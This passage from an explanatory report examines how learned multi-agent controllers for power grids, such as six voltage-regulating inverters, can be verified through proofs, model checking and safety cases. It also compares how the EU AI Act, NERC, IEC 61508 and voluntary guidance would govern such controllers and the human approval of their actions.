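where κ is the share of V that the controller removes at each step and d is the most that a disturbance can add. If d/κ is no larger than ρ, the system can never leave the safe region. Suppose κ is 0.1 and ρ is 6. From the boundary, the controller reduces V to 5.4. A disturbance of 0.5 then raises it to 5.9, which is still inside, but a disturbance of 0.7 would raise it to 6.1 and the proof would fail.

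The proof covers an unlimited number of steps, but only for the modelled system and for disturbances up to d. If a storm disconnects two inverters, the equations change and the engineers need a new proof.

For small controllers, the physical model can be harder to bound than the neural network. In the benchmarks that *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses, most of the excess width in the bounds comes from the physical system's equations. One controller has 500 neurons, but in the first pass only seven could switch between on and off within the range under study, so the network was nearly linear there and easy to bound. A faster network verifier would therefore help little with such a system.

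### Model checking a team

Model checking is an older form of verification that explores the states a system can reach and calculates the exact probability of an event. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) applied it to trained teams of agents. In one task, four agents each controlled a machine in a simulated factory. The full model had 10.3 million states and 2 billion transitions, and a standard model checker ran out of memory after 22 minutes.

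Gross and colleagues instead built only the part of the model that the trained policies could reach. They calculated a 58% probability that the team would finish all its jobs, using about 11,600 states and two hours and 20 minutes. The method can therefore give an exact figure for a poor team as well as a good one. In a simpler puzzle where neighbours at a table share forks, they could check up to 18 agents, but the model became too large with 19.

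The same study also tested denoisers, neural networks that try to correct falsified observations. In a railway task, the probability that some train would fail to arrive rose from 1% to 10% under attack, and the denoisers brought it back to 1%. In the fork puzzle, adding denoisers made a team of three agents certain to fail even without an attack, though the team had previously failed only when attacked. A developer who adds a defence therefore has to verify the team again with the defence in place.

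In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) checked teams of simulated drones that send each other messages while looking for targets on a 20-by-20 grid. They trained a decision tree to imitate each neural network, because a tree is easier to check. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. They then used a model checker to examine the drones in pairs and added up the collision probabilities of all the pairs. The sum is an upper limit on the team's collision probability if the figure for each pair is correct.

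| Drones | Pairs | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 142,000 | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 1.28 million | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 21 | 9.87 million | 3 hours 46 minutes |

For five drones, the calculated probability of a collision was 0.3% per episode, below the 1% limit. In 10,000 simulated episodes with the original networks, the collision rate was 0.2%.

The proof is about the trees, however, and the link to the networks is weak. If a tree and a network disagree on a share ε of decisions, the probability of a collision with the networks is at most

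p_tree + H × ε

where H is the number of steps. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the limit is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, this guarantees nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To guarantee less than 1%, the trees would have to match the networks in more than 99.996% of decisions.

The estimates for the pairs are also uncertain because they rely on a simplified model of how the other drones behave. Farooq and Iqbal estimate the resulting error at up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for 21 pairs. Adding 1.68 points to their estimate of 0.41% for seven drones gives 2.09%, which is over the limit, although they write that the total would still be well below 1%.

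Even a 0.3% collision rate is high under IEC 61508. If each step lasted one second, that would mean about five collisions per 100 hours, more than 5,000 times the SIL 1 limit.

Policies with a memory are even harder to verify, because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) studied two such agents that had to push a box together. They trained a classifier to recognise which memories can actually occur, then sampled from those. On the larger of two grids, the worse agent failed to push when it should have in 1.7% of cases, with an error margin of 2.1 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 4%.

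In a navigation task for one agent, sampling from all conceivable memories gave a violation rate of 24%, while using the classifier to sample only realistic ones gave 1.4%. The lower figure matched the result of an exact method, but that method did not finish within 45 minutes on a 16-by-16 grid.

Marzari and Marchesini check each agent separately and report the worst result, which takes less computation than checking them together. But if two agents are each wrong 1.7% of the time, and never in the same situation, then one or the other is wrong 3.4% of the time. Separate checks can also miss actions that are safe alone but not together, such as two agents each disconnecting one of two parallel power lines. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists when separate checks are enough to guarantee a team's safety as an open question.

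### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Since no single method is enough, developers can combine several in a safety case. A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each step. For the six inverters on the 33-bus feeder, the main claim might be that the policies cause less than one dangerous overvoltage per 100,000 hours.

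The operator could divide this claim in two by showing that the policies propose a dangerous action at most once in 1,000 hours and that a safety layer misses at most one dangerous action in 100. Together, these figures give at most one failure in 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, the operator could support the first figure with 3,000 hours in which the policies propose nothing dangerous, and the second with a test in which the layer blocks all of 300 dangerous actions. This would take about four months instead of 34 years, although the confidence that both figures hold would be only about 90%.

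The multiplication is valid only if the safety layer fails independently of the policies. Suppose 5% of the dangerous proposals are caused by a faulty meter whose readings also cause the safety layer to approve them. The layer then misses about 6% of dangerous proposals instead of 1%, and the feeder has about six times as many failures as the safety case predicts.

The operator can collect the 3,000 hours in shadow operation, in which the policies receive live data and propose actions but the existing controller stays in charge. This tests the software with real meters, delays and weather, but not how the feeder would respond to the policies' actions. If a policy proposes to absorb a lot of reactive power and droop control absorbs little, the next voltage reading reflects what droop control did. Six policies that would work against each other could therefore look harmless.

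Staged authority addresses this by giving the policies real control in small steps. The stages below are invented.

| Stage | What the policies may do | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Propose actions only | The feeder's response |
| Advice | Act if a person approves | Fast decisions, and what happens when nobody answers |
| Limited control | Move one inverter by up to 10% of its range | Interaction between agents |
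| Full control in good weather | Move all six inverters freely | Storms and damaged equipment |
| Full control | Operate in all conditions | Events that have not yet happened |

The operator monitors the policies at every stage and decides in advance which results would move them back a stage. If the safety case is based on one blocked action per 1,000 hours and the layer blocks five in that time, the assumed rate is probably too low, because at that rate five or more would occur in only about one in 270 such periods. Counting blocked actions and near misses gives a warning much sooner than waiting for accidents, provided that they have the same causes as accidents.

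### Is such a combination sufficient?

The argument for combining methods is that each covers a weakness of another. Farooq and Iqbal, for example, recommend monitoring the drones during operation as well, because their proofs assume random starting positions and may not hold for other starting conditions. Limiting a controller's authority also reduces the harm an undiscovered fault can do. If one inverter can move only a tenth of its range and droop control can correct the result, the operator does not need 34 years of evidence before starting.

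The argument against relying on a combination of methods is that they share assumptions. The simulator, the formal proof and the safety layer may all use the same inaccurate model of the feeder, in which case three apparently separate pieces of evidence would fail together. Most operating hours also come from ordinary conditions. To show that a controller fails in fewer than 10% of severe storms, an operator would need about 30 storms without a failure, which would take ten years in a region with three a year. Philip Koopman's demand that Waymo prove it can handle an earthquake reflects the same concern, since a company's cars can drive for years without experiencing one.

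Theory does not yet fill this gap. CPS-VO's project description, *Certified Robust Learning for Multi-Agent Planning and Control*, calls theoretical guarantees for learned teams an open problem when sensors are noisy or agents fail. The US National Science Foundation is funding the project until May 2027.

The case that testing and proof can be enough is therefore fairly strong for a few inverters with limited authority and a fallback that works without them, but weak for a team that must control a damaged grid during a storm. Between these cases, much depends on whether the protections fail independently of the policies. An operator can test part of this by feeding the same false readings to the policies and the safety layer and counting how often both go wrong.

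## What do laws, standards and operators ask before such a controller may act?

An operator with a good safety case still has to satisfy regulators, who have few specific limits to check it against. As of December 2026, neither EU nor US law specifies how often a learned grid controller may fail dangerously or how much sensor error it must tolerate. The binding rules mostly govern a supplier's procedures or the condition of the grid, and most documents about AI on power grids are voluntary.

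### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets strict duties for "high-risk" AI. Its Annex III list of high-risk uses includes safety components used in managing and operating road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. According to a recital, such components directly protect the infrastructure or people, but the infrastructure can function without them.

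The six inverters on the 33-bus feeder may fall under this definition, depending on what the operator uses them for. If the operator relies on their policy to prevent overvoltage, the policy is probably a safety component, because its failure could damage customers' equipment. It probably isn't one if it only reduces energy losses within limits that other equipment enforces. If a separate safety layer checks every action, the operator could argue that only the layer is a safety component. A regulator could answer that a bad policy still endangers property whenever the layer misses an unsafe action.

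Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. The supplier must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The supplier must also protect the system against manipulated training data and inputs designed to mislead it. The article sets no numerical thresholds for these duties, so the supplier has to decide what is appropriate and justify it.

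The Act also lets suppliers of critical infrastructure systems assess those systems themselves, without an outside body. A substantial change requires a new assessment, but changes that the supplier planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. An operator who retrains the inverters' policies every three months would therefore want the supplier to describe the retraining in advance. If a controller seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the supplier must report the disruption within two days of learning of it.

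These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. A controller already on the market by then is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards on subjects including risk management, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. Once the EU has formally accepted such a standard, the law presumes that a supplier who follows it meets the corresponding duty. Without one, a supplier and a regulator can disagree about what "appropriate" robustness means and have no agreed test to settle it.

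### Grid rules in the United States

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces in the United States. The standards cover the high-voltage grid and large power stations but generally not local feeders. A learned topology controller on a transmission grid would therefore have to operate within them, while the six inverters would mostly fall outside them.

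The standards mainly concern results. A transmission operator must keep lines within their limits and meet the N-1 criterion, whether a dispatcher or a program makes the decisions. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) notes that companies can face penalties even for unintentional violations. It leaves open whether a company would face the same enforcement for a violation caused by an AI system as for one caused by human error.

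NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards predate most of this technology. According to an opinion post on Energy Central, they contain nothing for or against AI. They require strict control of access and software changes, which will probably be difficult for companies that update their models often, according to Mondaq. A controller that is retrained every few months has this problem because each newly trained policy is a software change.

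New requirements for AI tools are unlikely to come soon. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), a draft from August, lists AI tools among the main subjects of the next three years. But none of the nine projects NERC expects to finish before it changes its drafting process is about AI tools. The new process should be fully in place in late 2027. Progress after that may be slow, since 82% of first ballots on draft standards failed in 2026, as did 59% of third ballots.

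AI also ranks low among the industry's security concerns. For a review of the CIP standards, NERC surveyed the industry about 21 emerging risks and received 88 responses. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that attacks on AI tools ranked 18th, one place below attacks on the systems that control groups of small generators and batteries. None of the recommended changes to the standards concerns AI. The survey covered only security threats, so it does not show how worried the industry is about controllers failing without an attack.

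State regulators oversee the local networks that NERC does not. As of August 2026, no state utility commission had addressed AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq. Only Arizona's commission had opened a formal inquiry. It asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, a list that did not include real-time control.

### Voluntary guidance

Several public bodies have tried to fill the gap with guidance. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published four principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) summarises them for power companies. The first two are to understand AI and to consider whether it suits the task. The other two concern governance and building safety and security into the system, and an operator could follow all four without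 setting a tolerable failure rate.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, ties safeguards to the possible harm. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that actions with serious consequences, such as automatic protection, may need a fallback and manual control, while customer energy reports can be more automated. It also notes that small utilities face less regulation than large ones and often buy finished products because they cannot test several themselves. The utilities least able to examine a controller may therefore also be among those with the fewest restrictions on installing it. The laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* guides utilities through a similar analysis, from choosing a use for AI to choosing safeguards based on the consequences of failure.

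The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, is developing something closer to a test, called SAFERai.power. It was announced in August (EPRI, 2026) with more than 25 founding members, including utilities, technology companies and regulators. The project is meant to produce a list of failure modes and levels of autonomy, templates for the evidence that suppliers and operators should provide, and an open-source assessment tool. Its aim, according to EPRI's *SAFERai* page, is a common way to evaluate AI by its use, consequences, autonomy and operating context. If the tool includes pass marks for particular faults, it could give operators the measure that the law doesn't provide.

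Britain has also chosen guidance over new law. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), the second edition of guidance from the energy regulator Ofgem, works within existing energy regulation and calls for clear accountability and assurance in proportion to the risk. Ofgem has consulted on separate good-practice guidance in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*.

### Robotaxi rules with time limits

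California's rules for driverless cars are more specific about emergencies. A 2024 state law, in force since July 2026, requires companies to provide a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and a way to talk to someone through the car. Officials can also send an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. During the San Francisco blackout, at least one caller to Waymo waited 53 minutes. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted regulations in 2026, after the blackout, that require companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

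An inspector can check these limits with a telephone and a clock, which makes them easier to check than a duty to be "appropriately" robust. But they apply to the company's response, and a car trapped behind other stopped cars cannot leave an area no matter how quickly the company tells it to. Neither limit sets how many remote workers a fleet needs when hundreds of cars send requests for help at once, which was the main problem in San Francisco.

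### Functional-safety standards and learned parts

IEC 61508, which sets the SIL failure rates, was not written for learned policies. Its tables of software techniques list two relevant ones as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4: using AI to correct faults, and dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges its own functions after a failure. A team of inverters that learns to compensate for a broken one does something similar to both.

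ISO and IEC addressed the gap in a technical report, TR 5469, published in 2024. It classifies AI in two ways. One is by use, from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that is kept so separate that it cannot affect one. The other is by how well engineers can assure the technology:

- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers AI that does not fully fit those standards, but for which engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods to achieve them.
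- Class III covers AI for which they cannot do even that.

A small neural network with a few inputs and a formal proof might qualify for Class II. A team of policies controlling a storm-damaged grid looks more like Class III, because nobody can yet state all the properties it would need, let alone verify them. For learned parts, the report describes measures such as a supervising function that keeps the output within safe limits and a switch to a simpler backup. These are essentially the safety layers and Simplex designs that researchers have tested on grids and robots.

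A technical report only gives guidance. The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Even a specification with requirements is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract refers to it.

### One voltage controller under all these rules

The table shows how the main rules treat the three hazards when a utility wants to give the six inverters' policies full control of voltage on the 33-bus feeder. One of these rules, IEEE 1547, is a standard for connecting solar inverters and other small generators to local grids, and many US states and utilities require it. The NERC row shows what would apply if the controller worked on the transmission grid instead.

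| Rule | Is it binding? | Sensor noise | Actuator faults | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027, if the controller is a safety component | In words: resilience to errors, and protection against misleading inputs | In words: resilience to faults, backup plans | In words: only as faults in the system's environment |
| NERC standards | Yes, on the transmission grid | In words: procedures for data quality | With a number: the grid must withstand the loss of any one component | In words: planners must study extreme events |
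| IEEE 1547 | Where a state or utility requires it | With a number: the inverter must measure steady voltage to within 1% | Omitted | With a number, for one effect: inverters must disconnect within 2 seconds if their section is accidentally cut off |
| IEC 61508 | If a regulator or contract requires it | With a number: dangerous failures per hour for the whole safety function | With the same number | In words: analysis of common-cause failures |
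| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | In words | Left to IEC 61508 | In words: conditions unlike the training data |

The numbers in the table are of limited help for learned controllers. The 1% limit in IEEE 1547 applies to the inverter's own measurement, not to the regional data feed that the policies use. It also does not require the voltage to stay within its limits when the measurement is wrong by 1%. The two-second rule, written for ordinary inverters, suits learned ones too, but it only covers switching the inverter off. The utility would still need its own rule for when the policies may resume control.

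IEC 61508 comes closest to a complete requirement, because its target failure rate covers the meter, the policy and the inverter together. But it gives no accepted way to show that a learned policy meets the target, and the utility must decide which storms to include in the calculation. None of the existing rules would require the utility to test the hazards in combination, though ISO's draft on the robustness of neural networks would.

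Suhail Ahmad Rana, a specialist in industrial cybersecurity, wrote the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) to make such duties more concrete for the high-voltage grid. Published in April 2026, it has 111 controls (safeguards or procedures that an auditor can check) in 11 areas of risk. In *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure*, Rana describes the framework as an addition to the CIP standards, not a replacement. It maps its controls to those standards and to four other frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

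Rana argues that no mandatory standard currently covers the integrity of a model, attacks that mislead it, gradual drift in its performance or its influence on human operators. The first three are relevant to the inverters, and the last matters wherever a dispatcher approves a policy's suggestions. Of the three hazards in the table, this list deals most directly with false sensor data, and it doesn't include stuck inverters or storms. Controls also cannot replace a performance limit, because a utility could document its model, monitor it for drift and restrict access to it, and still not know what happens to the voltage when two inverters fail.

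The framework is voluntary and is one person's proposal. It would be most useful for organising the evidence in a safety case, with separate tests for the physical faults.

### How much authority controllers have now

Most grid operators do not yet let learned systems act by themselves. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI to manage and plan assets, but only 23% for daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice. Forecasting load does not involve sending commands to equipment such as inverters, so the share that uses AI for control is presumably well below 23%.

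The deployments that operators have made public follow this pattern. Dairyland Power Cooperative, a US electricity supplier, launched a private language-model system called VoltWrite in 2025 and now offers it to other cooperatives. VoltWrite helps staff but doesn't operate the grid. Stewart and colleagues give the example of field inspectors who use it through connected glasses.

In November 2019, State Grid's company in Jiangsu province, China, installed a prototype voltage controller, trained by reinforcement learning, in its control centre. It exchanges data with the centre's software every five minutes. The published results come from calculations on real snapshots of the grid. They show that the controller can keep up with live data, but not how the grid responds to months of its decisions. It is also a single controller, and no operator appears to have reported using a jointly trained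 team for closed-loop control of a public power grid.

Robotaxis already have much more authority than this. Each car steers and brakes without approval, and remote staff only answer questions. Regulators accepted this after years of test driving, first with a safety driver in the car. A grid operator cannot copy this approach exactly, because a person in a control room may not be able to reverse a cascading failure the way a safety driver can brake.

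One proposal sets out the steps between advice and full control. T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI* recommends five levels:

| Level | What the AI may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Fully manual operation |
| 1 | Advise, while a person acts | Detecting anomalies, sorting alarms |
| 2 | Prepare an action for a person to approve | Plans for switching lines or sending repair crews |
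| 3 | Act, while a person can override it | Restoring power after a fault, in scenarios approved in advance |
| 4 | Act with full autonomy | Not permitted on any system connected to the high-voltage grid |

Under these rules, the six inverters could not operate as their designers intended. The inverters change their settings every three minutes in all conditions, but the proposal limits level 3 to restoring power in approved scenarios. At level 2, a person would have to approve every change.

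### Can a person approve every action?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or override its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. The Act does not go as far as level 2 and does not require a person to approve each action on a power grid.

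Having a dispatcher approve each action would take a lot of time. A team of controllers that acts on one feeder every three minutes makes 480 joint decisions a day. If each approval takes one minute, approvals would take eight hours a day for one feeder and 24 hours for three. The dispatcher would also be too slow in an emergency that develops as fast as the Iberian blackout did.

Most of those decisions would be harmless, which makes it hard for the dispatcher to stay alert. Suppose, using invented figures, that one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and the dispatcher catches 90% of the dangerous ones. One dangerous action then gets through in every 10,000 decisions, or about every three weeks, which is 200 times the highest rate allowed at SIL 1.

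Researchers have looked for ways to use human knowledge without needing a person at every step. Akter and Nazaripouya trained a single controller to operate capacitors and batteries on a simulated 13-bus feeder (*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation*, July 2026). The "human" is a program that imitates an operator's reasoning and is active only during training.

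At each step, the program first simulates the controller's proposed action. If any voltage would go out of range, it tries switching a capacitor on or off. If that isn't enough, it changes the battery's reactive power by

ΔQ = ΔV / S

where ΔV is the change in voltage needed to get back to the limit and S is how much the voltage moves per unit of reactive power. Suppose a bus would reach 1.06, which is 0.01 too high, and each extra kilovar absorbed lowers the voltage by 0.0001. The battery then has to absorb 100 kilovars more. If the voltage is still out of range, the program changes the battery's active power as well. The controller learns from both the rejected action and the corrected one, with a lower reward for the first.

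Akter and Nazaripouya then switched the program off and tested the trained controller for 50 simulated days of 24 steps each. Their reported percentages correspond to 45,600 voltage readings.

| Training method | Readings out of range | Largest deviation from 1.0 | Power loss (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,288 | 0.075 | 11.0 |
| SAC, another standard algorithm | 222 | 0.058 | 5.0 |
| SAC with an adjustable penalty for violations | 185 | 0.061 | 5.4 |
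| An earlier method with rule-based corrections | 166 | 0.057 | 5.6 |
| The new method | 0 | 0.049 | 4.4 |

This is good evidence that corrections during training can teach a controller to avoid violations, but weak evidence that the controller would be safe in service. The new method also had the lowest energy losses. By the rule of three, 50 days without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to 6% of days, or about 22 days a year. The largest deviation was only 0.0011 below the limit of 0.05, and a typical smart-meter error of 0.5% is more than four times that margin. The tests varied the load but did not include meter errors or equipment faults.

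Despite its title, the study also provides no evidence about human approval. The program checks every action without fatigue and works with an exact simulation of the feeder. A dispatcher has none of these advantages and may have only the same faulty readings as the policy. If so, a safety case should not count the dispatcher's approval as independent protection.

People can contribute more by setting limits in advance, when they have time to think. Each morning, a dispatcher could decide how far inverter settings may change, which voltages should trigger droop control and when the policies must stop. An automatic safety layer would enforce those decisions every three minutes. The utility could test the dispatcher separately by mixing simulated dangerous proposals with ordinary ones and counting how many of the dangerous ones the dispatcher rejects.
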